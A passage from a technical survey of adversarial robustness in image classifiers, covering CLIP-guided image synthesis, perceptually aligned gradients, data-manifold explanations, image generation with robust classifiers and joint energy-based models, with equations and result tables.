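The method also makes the search robust to random changes in the image. At each of 100 steps, it averages gradients over three CLIP models and over 32 copies of the image, which are shifted by up to 56 pixels and have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 added. Generating an image takes seconds on one graphics processor. The results include recognisable landscapes, buildings and national flags, and repeated runs with the same description produce different pictures. When the target is the vector of an existing image, which has only 512 numbers, the method recovers the image's main elements and style but not its exact details.

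Fort and Whitaker's evidence for the quality of their generated images is mainly example pictures. They also show that the power in a generated image falls with the square of spatial frequency, as in natural photographs. This is a weak test, because random noise with the same spectrum looks like clouds. They did not compare the generated images with CLIP's training images. They add corrective descriptions to steer the search away from written words and overlapping images. They also found that some CLIP models worked very badly for no obvious reason.

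Fort and Whitaker's comparisons help separate the contribution of the representation from that of robustness. Optimizing pixels directly produced adversarial patterns. Using random changes and several models gave the image some structure, but it became coherent only with the layered representation.

The second comparison comes from Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, who added one component at a time while optimizing a picture of the University of Cambridge:

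| Components of the search | Result |
|---|---|
| Full-resolution pixels only | Looks like noise |
| Pixel noise added | A hint of structure, still mostly noise |
| Random shifts also added | Recognisable shapes of buildings |
| All resolutions also added | A clearly interpretable picture |

Noise, which the smoothed score uses to measure robustness, made the smallest visible difference. Shifts made a larger difference, as expected from the linear argument. Each comparison uses very few pictures, and neither includes the layered representation without noise and shifts. Fort and Whitaker report that the random changes and the representation work only in combination, so the results don't support attributing the effect to either one alone.

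The method also works on ordinary classifiers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan used seven networks trained on ImageNet labels and maximised the probability of a class for all seven at once, with pixel noise, small shifts and all resolutions. When asked what the pictures showed, the chatbots GPT-4 and Gemini Advanced answered correctly in all eight cases. Using seven networks adds another kind of robustness, because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one network may not work on the others.

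### Classifiers that give recognisable optima

Fort and Lakshminarayanan also built a classifier that receives four copies of a CIFAR image at resolutions from 32 × 32 down to 4 × 4, each with random noise, shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It combines predictions from several layers so that one overconfident layer can't decide the result. Plain gradient ascent on this classifier, starting from a uniform grey image, produces recognisable pictures of the target class.

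They also reported high adversarial robustness. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel, the best version without adversarial training was about 72% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They proposed that a model whose adversarial images typically make sense to people will also be adversarially robust.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found that the classifier's randomness and its way of combining layers hid the gradients that an attack needs. They trained models with the released code and used attacks that accounted for both features. On 100 test images, the accuracies were these:

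| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Adapted attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

An earlier version of this evaluation reported almost no robustness. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, showed that a bug let the perturbations grow to as much as 20 times the permitted size. The table gives the corrected results. Fort also attacked a stronger version of the classifier and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100, still less than half the original figure. He argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, most of the audience agreed with the classifier about two attacked pictures when choosing from a short list of classes. Two pictures are too few to show how common this is, and Zhang and colleagues found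 that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

The pictures remain recognisable despite the lower robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that gradients can resemble the target class even when a classifier has little adversarial robustness. So recognisable images from a search are not evidence that the classifier is robust, and an experimenter may not need a very robust one to get them.

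A different architecture can produce recognisable optima without added noise, shifts or layered images. Krotov and Hopfield (2017, *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*) trained networks that compare a digit with 2,000 learned patterns, raise the strength of each match to a power n and add up the results. They started from Gaussian noise and followed the gradient towards each class. The search produced speckle when n was 2 or 3, and images that they describe as plausible handwritten digits when n was 20 or 30. The networks' test errors were similar, between 1.44% and 1.80%.

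The power n determines how many patterns influence the gradient. Each pattern pulls the image towards itself with a weight proportional to its match raised to the power n − 1. A match that is 10% stronger counts 1.1 times as much when n = 2, but about 16 times as much when n = 30. At high powers, most learned patterns are also prototypes of single digits instead of features that several digits share. The search therefore produces an image close to the best-matching prototype, so the result is typical of its class but not necessarily a sample of how people write.

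High powers also made the classifier harder to fool. Images on the decision boundary of the n = 30 network looked like blends of two digits, and that network correctly classified 97% of the adversarial images made with the low-power networks. These results show that accuracy doesn't determine whether a classifier's optima make sense, but they all come from small images of digits, so they don't show that the same design would work for photographs.

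### Wrong labels that survive transformation

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest counterexample. Its method, expectation over transformation, maximises the average log probability of a chosen wrong class over random changes to the image, while penalising visible differences from the original. Apart from the penalty, the objective is a smoothed score that averages over a wider range of changes than Gaussian noise.

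They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, picked a random wrong class for each, and tested the altered images on Inception-V3, an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The random changes combined rotation, scaling, shifts, changes of brightness and Gaussian noise, and each image went through 1,000 of them:

| Images | Views given the correct class | Views given the chosen wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 70.0% | 0.01% |
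| Altered photographs | 0.9% | 96.4% |

The wrong labels were more stable under the changes than the correct labels of the unaltered photographs, so ranking these images by label stability would usually put the altered ones first.

The effect also extended to physical objects. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface pattern and photographed it from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs, although it always recognised an unaltered print as a turtle. It classified a baseball with an altered surface as an espresso in 59 of 100 photographs.

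These images still resemble photographs, because they began as photographs and changed little, but they don't resemble the class that the classifier assigns to them. A stable label of "rifle" is therefore not evidence that an image looks like the training photographs of rifles. An optimizer can make the label survive a chosen set of changes without producing an image that looks like the object.

A wider range of changes makes the optimizer's task harder, and Athalye and colleagues found that it generally requires a larger perturbation. With a wide enough range, the optimizer might have to draw real features of the class to keep the label. The changes in viewpoint, lighting and camera noise used for the turtle did not require this.

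It is also not enough to test the finished image under changes that the search did not use. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that adversarial images optimized to survive only Gaussian noise also survived other transformations much better than ordinary adversarial images did. An image may therefore pass such a test only because the search optimized it to survive noise.

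## Why robust training makes gradients resemble the data

Unlike averaging over noise during a search, robust training changes the classifier itself, and its gradients then look like features of a class instead of random noise. Natural data are thought to lie near a low-dimensional surface called the data manifold. In the best-developed explanation, robust training removes much of the classifier's sensitivity to changes that lead off this surface, while the classification loss preserves sensitivity to changes along it. Measurements on small photographs support this explanation, but too much robustness makes the gradients less like the data again. Following a gradient that runs along the manifold also won't return an input that has left it.

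### Three ways to make a classifier robust

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L over the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average loss after an adversary has changed each example in the worst permitted way:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is an image, y its label and δ a perturbation no longer than ε. Finding the exact maximum is impractical for a deep network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

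1. Start from the training image or a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and take a step that raises the loss.
3. If the total change is now longer than ε, shorten it to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, often seven.
5. Update the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

For a linear classifier with score w·x and labels y = ±1, the worst perturbation moves x straight towards the decision boundary and lowers the margin y w·x by ε‖w‖, so the worst loss is log(1 + exp(−(y w·x − ε‖w‖))). A longer weight vector therefore reduces this loss only if it increases y w·x by more than it increases ε‖w‖. For a deep network and a small ε, the worst loss is about L + ε‖∇ₓL‖, so adversarial training acts much like a penalty on the length of the gradient.

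Gradient-norm regularisation directly penalises large input gradients by minimising L + λ‖∇ₓf‖², where L is the training loss, f is the classifier's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Hoffman and colleagues similarly penalised the Jacobian norm.

Randomized smoothing assigns each image the class with the highest smoothed probability, usually after training the network on noisy images. A high smoothed probability guarantees that no perturbation shorter than a certain length can change the label.

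### Gradients that look like the class

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel for digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and a reduced version of ImageNet. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise. Those of adversarially trained networks showed edges and other visible features, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. When the researchers used these gradients to change images by much more than the perturbations used in training, the images took on features of another class, and people could often mistake them for members of that class. The same procedure on ordinary networks produced noisy versions of the original images.

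They proposed that people also ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them comes to rely on features similar to those people use. They described the experiments as exploratory and noted that Ross and Doshi-Velez had already found more human-aligned gradients after penalising gradients in networks that recognised digits and letters.

This property became known as perceptually aligned gradients. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) used a smoothed ResNet-50 to test whether the property was specific to adversarial training. The base network was trained on ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise, not on adversarial examples. They took 300 gradient steps towards a randomly chosen class, averaging over 20 noise draws at each step. The total change could reach a length of 40, or about 0.1 per colour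 value in a standard 224 × 224 image.

The images came to resemble the chosen class, as they did with an adversarially trained network. With a noise level of σ = 1, the search tended to produce a single coherent object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the image. Adversarially training the smoothed network, which gives much better guaranteed robustness, made little visible difference. So more robustness doesn't always bring visibly better gradients, though Kaur and colleagues judged the images by eye.

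In the searches on ordinary networks described earlier, pixel noise alone produced only a hint of structure. The difference probably comes from training the base network on noisy images. Kaur and colleagues did not compare the noise-trained network with an ordinary one smoothed in the same way, which would have shown whether it does.

### Directions along and off the manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a geometric explanation. At an image x on the data manifold, some small changes, such as making a digit's strokes slightly thicker, keep the image on the manifold. These changes are tangent to the manifold. Off-manifold directions, such as adding faint speckle, are perpendicular to all of them.

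Let P be the projection onto the tangent directions and P⊥ the projection onto the perpendicular ones. Add Gaussian noise u to the image, and separately add only its off-manifold part, P⊥u. For one output f of the classifier, the off-manifold share of the response is

ρ = E[(f(x + P⊥u) − f(x))²] / E[(f(x + u) − f(x))²]

A classifier with a small ρ is relatively off-manifold robust, which means that little of its response to noise comes from off-manifold changes. Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small noise, ρ equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold:

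1. For small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is about ∇f·u. The average of its square is σ²‖∇f‖², by the same calculation that links the Jacobian norm to noise.
2. The response to off-manifold noise is about ∇f·(P⊥u). Because a perpendicular projection is symmetric, this equals (P⊥∇f)·u, and its mean square is σ²‖P⊥∇f‖².
3. Dividing the second average by the first cancels σ² and leaves ρ = ‖P⊥∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖².

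Having a gradient that lies along the manifold is therefore the same as having relative off-manifold robustness. Suppose the input space has two dimensions and the manifold is a horizontal line. If the gradient has a component of 1 along the line and 3 perpendicular to it, its squared length is 1 + 9 = 10, so 90% of the squared response comes from off-manifold changes. If training shrinks the perpendicular component to 0.2, that share falls to 0.04/1.04, or about 4%.

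In image space, a gradient with 90% of its squared length off the manifold would be a good result. If the manifold has 128 dimensions and the images have 3,072 values, a gradient pointing in a random direction has about 96% of its squared length off the manifold.

The proof doesn't show that robust training makes ρ small, and it covers only very small noise. How far the result extends to larger noise depends on the curvature of the manifold and on how quickly the gradient changes. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports the average cosine similarity between a network's gradients at an image and at slightly perturbed copies. It was 0.98 to 1.00 for three robust models, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A robust model's gradient is therefore a better guide to what happens a short distance away, although a stable gradient can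 still point off the manifold.

### Where an input lies and which way it moves

Novak and colleagues found that ordinary networks are less sensitive near their training data than at random inputs. Srinivas and colleagues found that, at real images, ordinary networks are more sensitive to changes off the data manifold than to changes along it. These findings don't conflict, because the first compares the locations of inputs and the second compares directions of change, although "off the manifold" can describe either.

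Suppose the gradient at a digit has a component of 1 along the manifold and 3 off it, while at an image of static both components are 10. The squared lengths are 10 and 200, so the mean squared response to noise is 20 times smaller at the digit, but 90% of that response comes from off-manifold changes. Comparing Jacobian norms would show that the digit is more stable than the static, but not that its response is mostly off-manifold, because the norm at each image adds up the responses in all directions. ρ measures that imbalance but can't be used to tell which image is more stable.

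A search for noise-resistant inputs depends on how the classifier's stability differs between inputs, while gradient ascent depends on the gradient's direction at each step. An ordinary classifier can be unusually stable at its training data even if its gradients there look like static.

### Why the loss protects one kind of sensitivity

Ordinary training hardly constrains a classifier's gradients in directions that lead off the data manifold. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a demonstration by Srinivas and Fleuret (2021) that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, we could add any function that is zero at every natural image but slopes steeply away from the manifold. Robust training removes much of this freedom because it also constrains the classifier's output around each example.

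A robustness penalty treats all directions alike, but Srinivas and colleagues point out that combining it with the classification loss favours gradients along the data manifold. The squared gradient norm is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part raises the classification loss, because the classifier uses that part to tell the classes apart. Reducing the off-manifold part does not raise this loss, because the training images never vary in those directions.

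In the two-dimensional example, put one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and let the score be a times the horizontal coordinate plus b times the vertical one. With a gradient-norm penalty, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵃ) + λ(a² + b²). If training starts from a = 1 and b = 3, it ends here:

| Penalty λ | Sensitivity along the line (a) | Sensitivity off the line (b) | Confidence on training points |
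|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keeps growing | stays at 3 | approaches 100% |
| 0.01 | 2.8 | 0 | 94% |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 76% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 56% |

Even the weakest penalty eventually removes b. With a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.01, b takes about 1,350 steps to fall from 3 to 0.2. Stronger penalties then reduce a, which the classifier needs.

The row without a penalty shows the leftover weights that Melamed and colleagues studied. In a linear model with a squared-error loss, weight decay has the same effect as the gradient penalty, and Srinivas and colleagues note that the optimal weights are then a weighted sum of training inputs. If the data lie in a flat subspace, so do the weights, so changing an input in a direction perpendicular to that subspace doesn't affect the model's output.

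This argument is not a proof for deep networks, because it assumes that training can adjust the two parts of the gradient independently, and a network's weights usually affect both.

### Signal, background and the best possible classifier

A gradient can lie along the data manifold and still carry no information about the class. For example, changing the background of a dog photograph from grass to sand keeps the image realistic but doesn't make it more like a cat. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide an image into a signal (the pixels that carry information about the label) and a distractor (the rest). They argue that gradients look meaningful when they lie along the signal manifold, the surface formed by the signal alone.

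They prove that this holds for the Bayes-optimal classifier, which knows exactly how probable each image is in each class. With equally common classes, its gradient is

∇log p(i | x) = ∇log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇log p(x | j)

The distractor doesn't depend on the label, so it adds the same vector d to every class's term. Because the probabilities p(j | x) sum to one, its contributions cancel, giving d − d = 0. If the data lie exactly on a manifold, this classifier is undefined off the manifold, so Srinivas and colleagues use a slightly noisy version of the data distribution that gives every image some probability.

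The distinction between signal and distractor doesn't apply to every dataset. Srinivas and colleagues say that ordinary MNIST has no distractor, and that in a dataset with many diverse classes the background may carry information about the label. They therefore added a distractor to MNIST by placing a letter A above or below each digit, then added noise to either the letter or the digit. An ordinary network was already more robust to noise on the letter, and an adversarially trained one was much more so. But noise on the digit also moves the image off the data manifold, so the test shows that robust networks depend on the right part of the image, but it doesn't show that their gradients follow the shapes of digits.

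The Bayes-optimal classifier need not be adversarially robust. Tsipras and colleagues describe a classification task in which the label y is ±1. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time, and many weak features are each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With 784 weak features and η = 1/7, their average gives the right label 99.997% of the time. An adversary who can shift every feature by 2/7 can change the weak features' mean to −ηy, which reduces the accuracy of their average to 0.003%. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy against this adversary. A linear classifier trained adversarially uses only the strong feature and is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

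The weak features all carry information about the label, so nearly every direction in this setting is part of the signal. The best classifier's gradient can therefore align perfectly with the signal even when small adversarial changes to the input easily fool the classifier. Robust training discards the weak features, which moves the gradient away from that of the best classifier. The features strong enough to remain after robust training may also be the ones people notice, which could help explain why robust gradients look meaningful even without the manifold argument.

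### Measurements and three regimes

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient-norm penalties, Gaussian noise and adversarial training. They varied the strength of each method and repeated the training with ten random seeds. They measured the results as follows:

1. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, described each photograph with 128 numbers. Its derivatives gave 128 estimated tangent directions at each image.
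2. They projected random noise onto the tangent or perpendicular directions, scaled it to a fixed length and recorded how far the class probabilities moved.
3. They compared each network's gradients with the score estimated by a diffusion model. The score is the gradient of the log probability of an image, and the model estimates it from the change that its denoiser would make to the image.
4. They measured the similarity of the two with LPIPS, which compares the images' activations in AlexNet and tends to agree with human judgements.

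All the training methods gave the same pattern, which Srinivas and colleagues divide into three regimes:

| Regime | Response off the manifold | Response along the manifold | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Falling, but still larger than along the manifold | Roughly constant | High | Look like noise |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Smaller than along the manifold | Roughly constant | High | Most similar to the score |
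| Excessive robustness | Small | Falling | Drops steeply | Less similar to the score |

On ImageNet, the gradients of adversarially trained networks were more similar to the score when the networks were more robust. Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks to be excessively robust on a 64 × 64 version of ImageNet, and both accuracy and similarity declined. Someone choosing a classifier for gradient ascent could therefore increase robustness until accuracy starts to fall sharply.

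The measurements don't show that most of a robust gradient lies along the manifold. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 dimensions, with 23 times as many directions off the manifold as along it. If perturbations of equal length have equal effects on and off the manifold, about 96% of the gradient's squared length is off the manifold, the same share as for a random vector. For that share to fall to half, perturbations off the manifold would need to have about 4.8 times less effect than those along it.

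The autoencoder may also affect the result. It represents each image with only 128 numbers and probably can't reproduce fine texture, so its off-manifold directions include details that vary between real photographs. Some of the apparent off-manifold robustness may be insensitivity to fine detail in general.

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and that a diffusion model's score is only a stand-in for the unknown gradient of the Bayes-optimal classifier.

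### Training the gradients directly

Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the reverse, whether training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients makes it robust. They trained only on unperturbed images and added a loss term that encourages alignment between each class score's gradient and a chosen direction. The term doesn't depend on the gradient's length, so it isn't simply another gradient-norm penalty.

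The simplest test used points on a line in two dimensions. The two classes alternated in clusters about 45 units apart, and an attack could move a point by 15 units, too little to put it in the other class's region. An ordinary network classified every clean test point correctly but had 0% accuracy under attack, because its decision boundary ran close to the line. A network trained so that its gradients pointed towards the nearest example of each class had 75.5% accuracy under attack.

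For photographs, Ganz and colleagues tried several target directions. The simplest pointed from the current image to one fixed image of the class or to the average image of the class. The most elaborate used a diffusion model's score for the class minus its score for images in general, which by Bayes' rule gives ∇log p(y | x). These are some of their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack:

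| Training | Clean images | Changes of length up to 0.5 | Changes up to 8/255 per colour value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one fixed image | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% | 11.2% |
| Gradients from a diffusion model | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, length-limited | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, limited per value | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

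Increasing the weight of the gradient term made the gradients more recognisable and the classifier more robust. On a vision transformer, the diffusion-based method reached 61.0% accuracy against length-limited attacks, compared with 43.0% for adversarial training against the same kind of attack. But the transformer was trained on a small dataset without pretraining, where adversarial training does badly.

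The fixed image's success suggests that realistic gradients aren't essential. A gradient that points from x towards an image r has the same direction as the gradient of −½‖x − r‖². This training therefore pushes the network towards comparing the input with one template per class. Such a classifier resists small pixel changes even if the templates are poor pictures of their classes.

Recognisable gradients don't guarantee robustness either, as the adapted attacks on the multi-resolution classifier showed. A gradient can look like the class and still have a faint off-manifold component that an attacker can exploit. *DeepDefense* (2025) trains a classifier so that the gradient of the loss is a multiple of the input itself, which means that, to first order, perturbations perpendicular to the input don't change the loss. Such a gradient looks exactly like the image but doesn't show how to make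 the image more typical of its class.

### Recent tests and a rival explanation

Some later work assumes that the manifold account is correct. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026), for example, uses adversarially trained networks to measure distances between images, on the assumption that the networks' gradients follow the manifold.

Measurements with image generators support part of the account. Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, used the surface formed by a generator's possible outputs in place of the data manifold. They measured the angle between this surface and an ordinary face classifier's loss gradient. The cosine of that angle, which equals √(1 − ρ), was only slightly higher than for random vectors, and it stayed low as the optimizer raised the classifier's confidence. A rising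 class score therefore doesn't mean that the search has reached a region where the gradients align with the data manifold.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, found that more adversarially robust face classifiers tended to reveal more about their training classes to attackers who adapted their methods. They suggest that gradients along meaningful directions could explain both the robustness and the leakage, but caution that a generator's manifold and the signal manifold are different surfaces.

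A rival explanation treats the classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to probable inputs. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* introduced this idea, and *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) develops it for adversarial training. If exp(zₖ(x)) is proportional to the joint probability of image x and class k, then the gradient of the class score zₖ equals ∇log p(x | k). On this view, robust gradients resemble the data because robust training gives the classifier a better implicit model of which images are probable.

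We can add the same function g(x) to every class score without changing any softmax probability. This leaves both the ordinary and the adversarial loss unchanged, but it can completely change the implicit model of the images. So the energy-based account doesn't yet explain why robust training would produce a useful g.

The two accounts also differ on inputs far from the data. If class scores track the probability of an image, their gradients should point back towards the manifold. If the classifier is merely insensitive to off-manifold changes, the gradient has almost no component in that direction, so an image of static keeps most of its static however long the search continues. The classifier would also keep the same label for images that move far off the manifold.

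*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compares the main directions of variation in natural images with those in a network's perceptual manifold, the set of all inputs that the network confidently assigns to a class. The overlap was no greater than chance in ordinary networks and only slightly greater in the most robust ones, where the natural directions were scattered across thousands of dimensions. Robust training may therefore improve the gradients at real photographs while leaving each class with a vast region of inputs that the network classifies confidently but that look nothing like photographs.

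## Generating images with a robustly trained classifier

Gradient ascent on an adversarially trained classifier can produce recognisable pictures of many classes, but the best-known version starts from images that already share statistics with the training data. Its ImageNet pictures scored well on a measure that rewards confident classification and poorly on one that compares them with real photographs. Later methods improved on these results by also training the classifier on inputs from outside the training data, or by using the classifier only to steer a diffusion model.

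### Raising a class score from a blurred start

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, adversarially trained one ResNet-50 for each dataset and used it to generate images as follows:

1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training images in the chosen class.
2. Draw a starting image x₀ from the normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
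3. Take 60 steps of projected gradient descent that lower the classification loss for the chosen class, which makes the class more probable, while keeping the image within a distance ε of x₀.

The search has no randomness of its own, so all the variety within a class comes from x₀.

The search moves the image much further than the perturbations used in training. Santurkar and colleagues trained against changes of length up to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet, but let the search move the image up to 30 and 40. On CIFAR-10, a distance of 30 changes each colour value by about 0.54 if spread evenly, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two images of uniform random static are typically about 23 apart, so this limit excludes very little. On ImageNet, the limit of 40 is about 0.1 per colour value, so the search can add outlines and texture or repaint part of the picture, but it can't change the colours much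 across the whole image.

### What the starting images take from the data

A draw from the fitted normal distribution is equivalent to a random blend of the class's training images. If these are x₁ to xₙ, and g₁ to gₙ are independent standard normal numbers, then

x₀ = μ + (1/√n) Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ − μ)

has exactly the required mean and covariance. ImageNet has about 1,300 images per class, so each one contributes with a typical weight of about 1/36, which may be negative. For these larger images, Santurkar and colleagues computed the statistics at a quarter of the resolution and enlarged the result by repeating pixels.

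Such a blend looks like a coloured blur. It keeps the class's usual colours, the smoothness of photographs and common patterns such as a bright area at the top. It contains no clear objects, because a covariance matrix records only how pairs of values vary together.

Someone who has the classifier but not the data can't compute μ or Σ, so the experiment doesn't show that a robust classifier alone is enough to generate images that resemble its training data. The starting point may matter a lot, because robust gradients may leave most of the static in an image that starts far from the data. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that a richer starting distribution, such as several normal distributions per class, would give better images, but this would require even more information from the data.

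The generated images show the features the classifier uses to separate the classes, whether or not those features belong to the object. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a network to tell horses from zebras, with a limit on the change to each colour value, it seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and the search failed to turn zebras into plausible horses. Limiting the total length of the change instead gave much better results. Training on many classes also helps, because the network has to learn finer distinctions. The ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate, but its gradients produced recognisable features of a wide range of classes.

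### Two measures of image quality

The Inception Score uses an ordinary ImageNet classifier, Inception, to label the generated images. If p(y | x) is its output for one image and p(y) the average output over all of them, the score is

exp(E[KL(p(y | x) ‖ p(y))])

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is high when Inception is confident about each image and the images cover many classes. Its maximum is 1,000, the number of classes.

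| Source of images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 |
| WGAN-GP | 8.4 | 11.6 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

BigGAN and WGAN-GP are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The robust classifier did worse than both on CIFAR-10 but better on ImageNet. The ImageNet image sizes differed slightly, though, with 224 × 224 for the classifier and 256 × 256 for BigGAN.

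The Inception Score doesn't compare generated images with real ones. A generator that could make only one perfect picture of each class would score close to the maximum. The score also favors images made by optimizing a classifier. Santurkar and colleagues describe their pictures as essentially adversarial examples, which often affect other classifiers too, so Inception may be more confident about them than their appearance justifies.

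The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with real ones. It takes the activations of both sets inside Inception, computes their means m and m′ and covariances C and C′, and combines them as follows:

FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

A lower FID is better, and zero means that the activations for the generated and real images have the same mean and covariance. The robust classifier's ImageNet images scored 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. FID can detect a lack of variety that the Inception Score misses, but it isn't affected by differences that leave the mean and covariance of the activations unchanged. It also doesn't penalise copying, since a generator that returned the training photographs would score close to zero. Neither FID nor the Inception Score distinguishes a plausible new image from a memorised one.

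### Class scores as an energy

Grathwohl and colleagues, in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019), introduced the energy-based view of a classifier, in which exp(zₖ(x)) is proportional to the joint probability of image x and class k. Summing over the classes gives

p(x) = Σₖ exp(zₖ(x)) / Z

where Z is the total over all possible images. Dividing the joint probability by p(x) gives back the usual softmax probability of class k, so the classifier's answers don't change. The energy, which is lower for more probable images, is minus the log of the sum:

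E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ(x))

Z is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every image, so the energies of two images are enough to determine which is more probable under the model and by what factor.

Ordinary training doesn't directly constrain the energy anywhere, because adding the same function g(x) to every class score lowers the energy at x by g(x) without changing the loss.

Training the classifier tends to lower the energy at the training images as a side effect. The loss pushes the correct class score up and the others down by the same total amount. If ten scores average zero and the correct one leads the rest by 10, they are 9 and −1, and the energy is about −9, compared with about −2.3 when all ten are zero. But a fooling image with the same scores as a real photograph has the same energy, so in this case the energy is only another measure of confidence.

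The class score splits into two parts:

zₖ(x) = log p(k | x) − E(x)

Raising a class score can increase either the classifier's confidence or the density it implies for the image. Santurkar and colleagues minimise the classification loss, −log p(k | x), so the implied density has no effect on their search. Their pictures are therefore not evidence that the classifier has a good model of which images are probable.

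### Training the energy on generated images

Grathwohl and colleagues call their trained version a joint energy-based model, or JEM. Training maximises log p(k | x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual classification objective. Maximising the second lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images sampled from the model. At the optimum, the sampled images have the same distribution as the data, so the two effects cancel.

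The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which repeatedly moves an image towards lower energy and adds a little noise. *Comparing SGLD and a fixed-noise predictor-corrector adaptation in canonical joint energy-based models* (Knopov, 2026) gives the settings used to reproduce JEM. Sampling takes 40 steps, and each step adds the full negative gradient of the energy and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. Most chains start from an image in a store of 10,000 earlier images, and the rest start from static.

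These settings make the procedure much closer to optimization than to sampling. Exact Langevin sampling pairs noise of standard deviation σ with a gradient step of σ²/2, which here is 0.00005. The actual step is 20,000 times larger, which corresponds to sampling from the density raised to the power 20,000, a distribution concentrated almost entirely on the lowest energies. Training therefore raises the energy wherever a short search ends up, which doesn't necessarily give the model the right density everywhere.

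JEM reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an FID of 38.4. Knopov reached nearly the same accuracy, 92.88%, but a worse FID of 44.5. All four of Knopov's training runs, including two that used a modified sampler, collapsed after 115 to 132 passes through the data. The loss rose by three to four orders of magnitude within one pass, and accuracy fell to 12% and 24% in the two runs where it was recorded.

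The learned energy was also a poor indicator of whether an image resembled the training data. Knopov compared CIFAR-10 photographs with SVHN house numbers at seven points during each of two runs. In one run, the house numbers had lower average energy at five of the seven points, so the model assigned them higher probability than the kind of photograph it was trained on. The best AUROC was only 56.8% in one run and 60.8% in the other, compared with the 67.0% that Grathwohl and colleagues had reported. Searching for low-energy images in such a model could easily lead away from the training distribution.

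According to *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026), researchers have tested these models almost exclusively on images. Little is known yet about how well they work on other data, such as tables of records.

### Attacking inputs outside the data

Adversarial training can replace JEM's unstable sampling. *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability* (2022) interprets adversarial examples as the negative samples of an energy-based model, which play the same role as the images JEM generates during training. But ordinary adversarial training only perturbs real images slightly, so to constrain the classifier farther from them, the attack has to start from other inputs.

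RATIO, a method that Augustin, Meinke and Hein introduced in 2020, attacks unrelated images as well. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, give its loss as

L = E_data[max L_CE(x′, y)] + λ E_out[max L_CE(x′, 1/K)]

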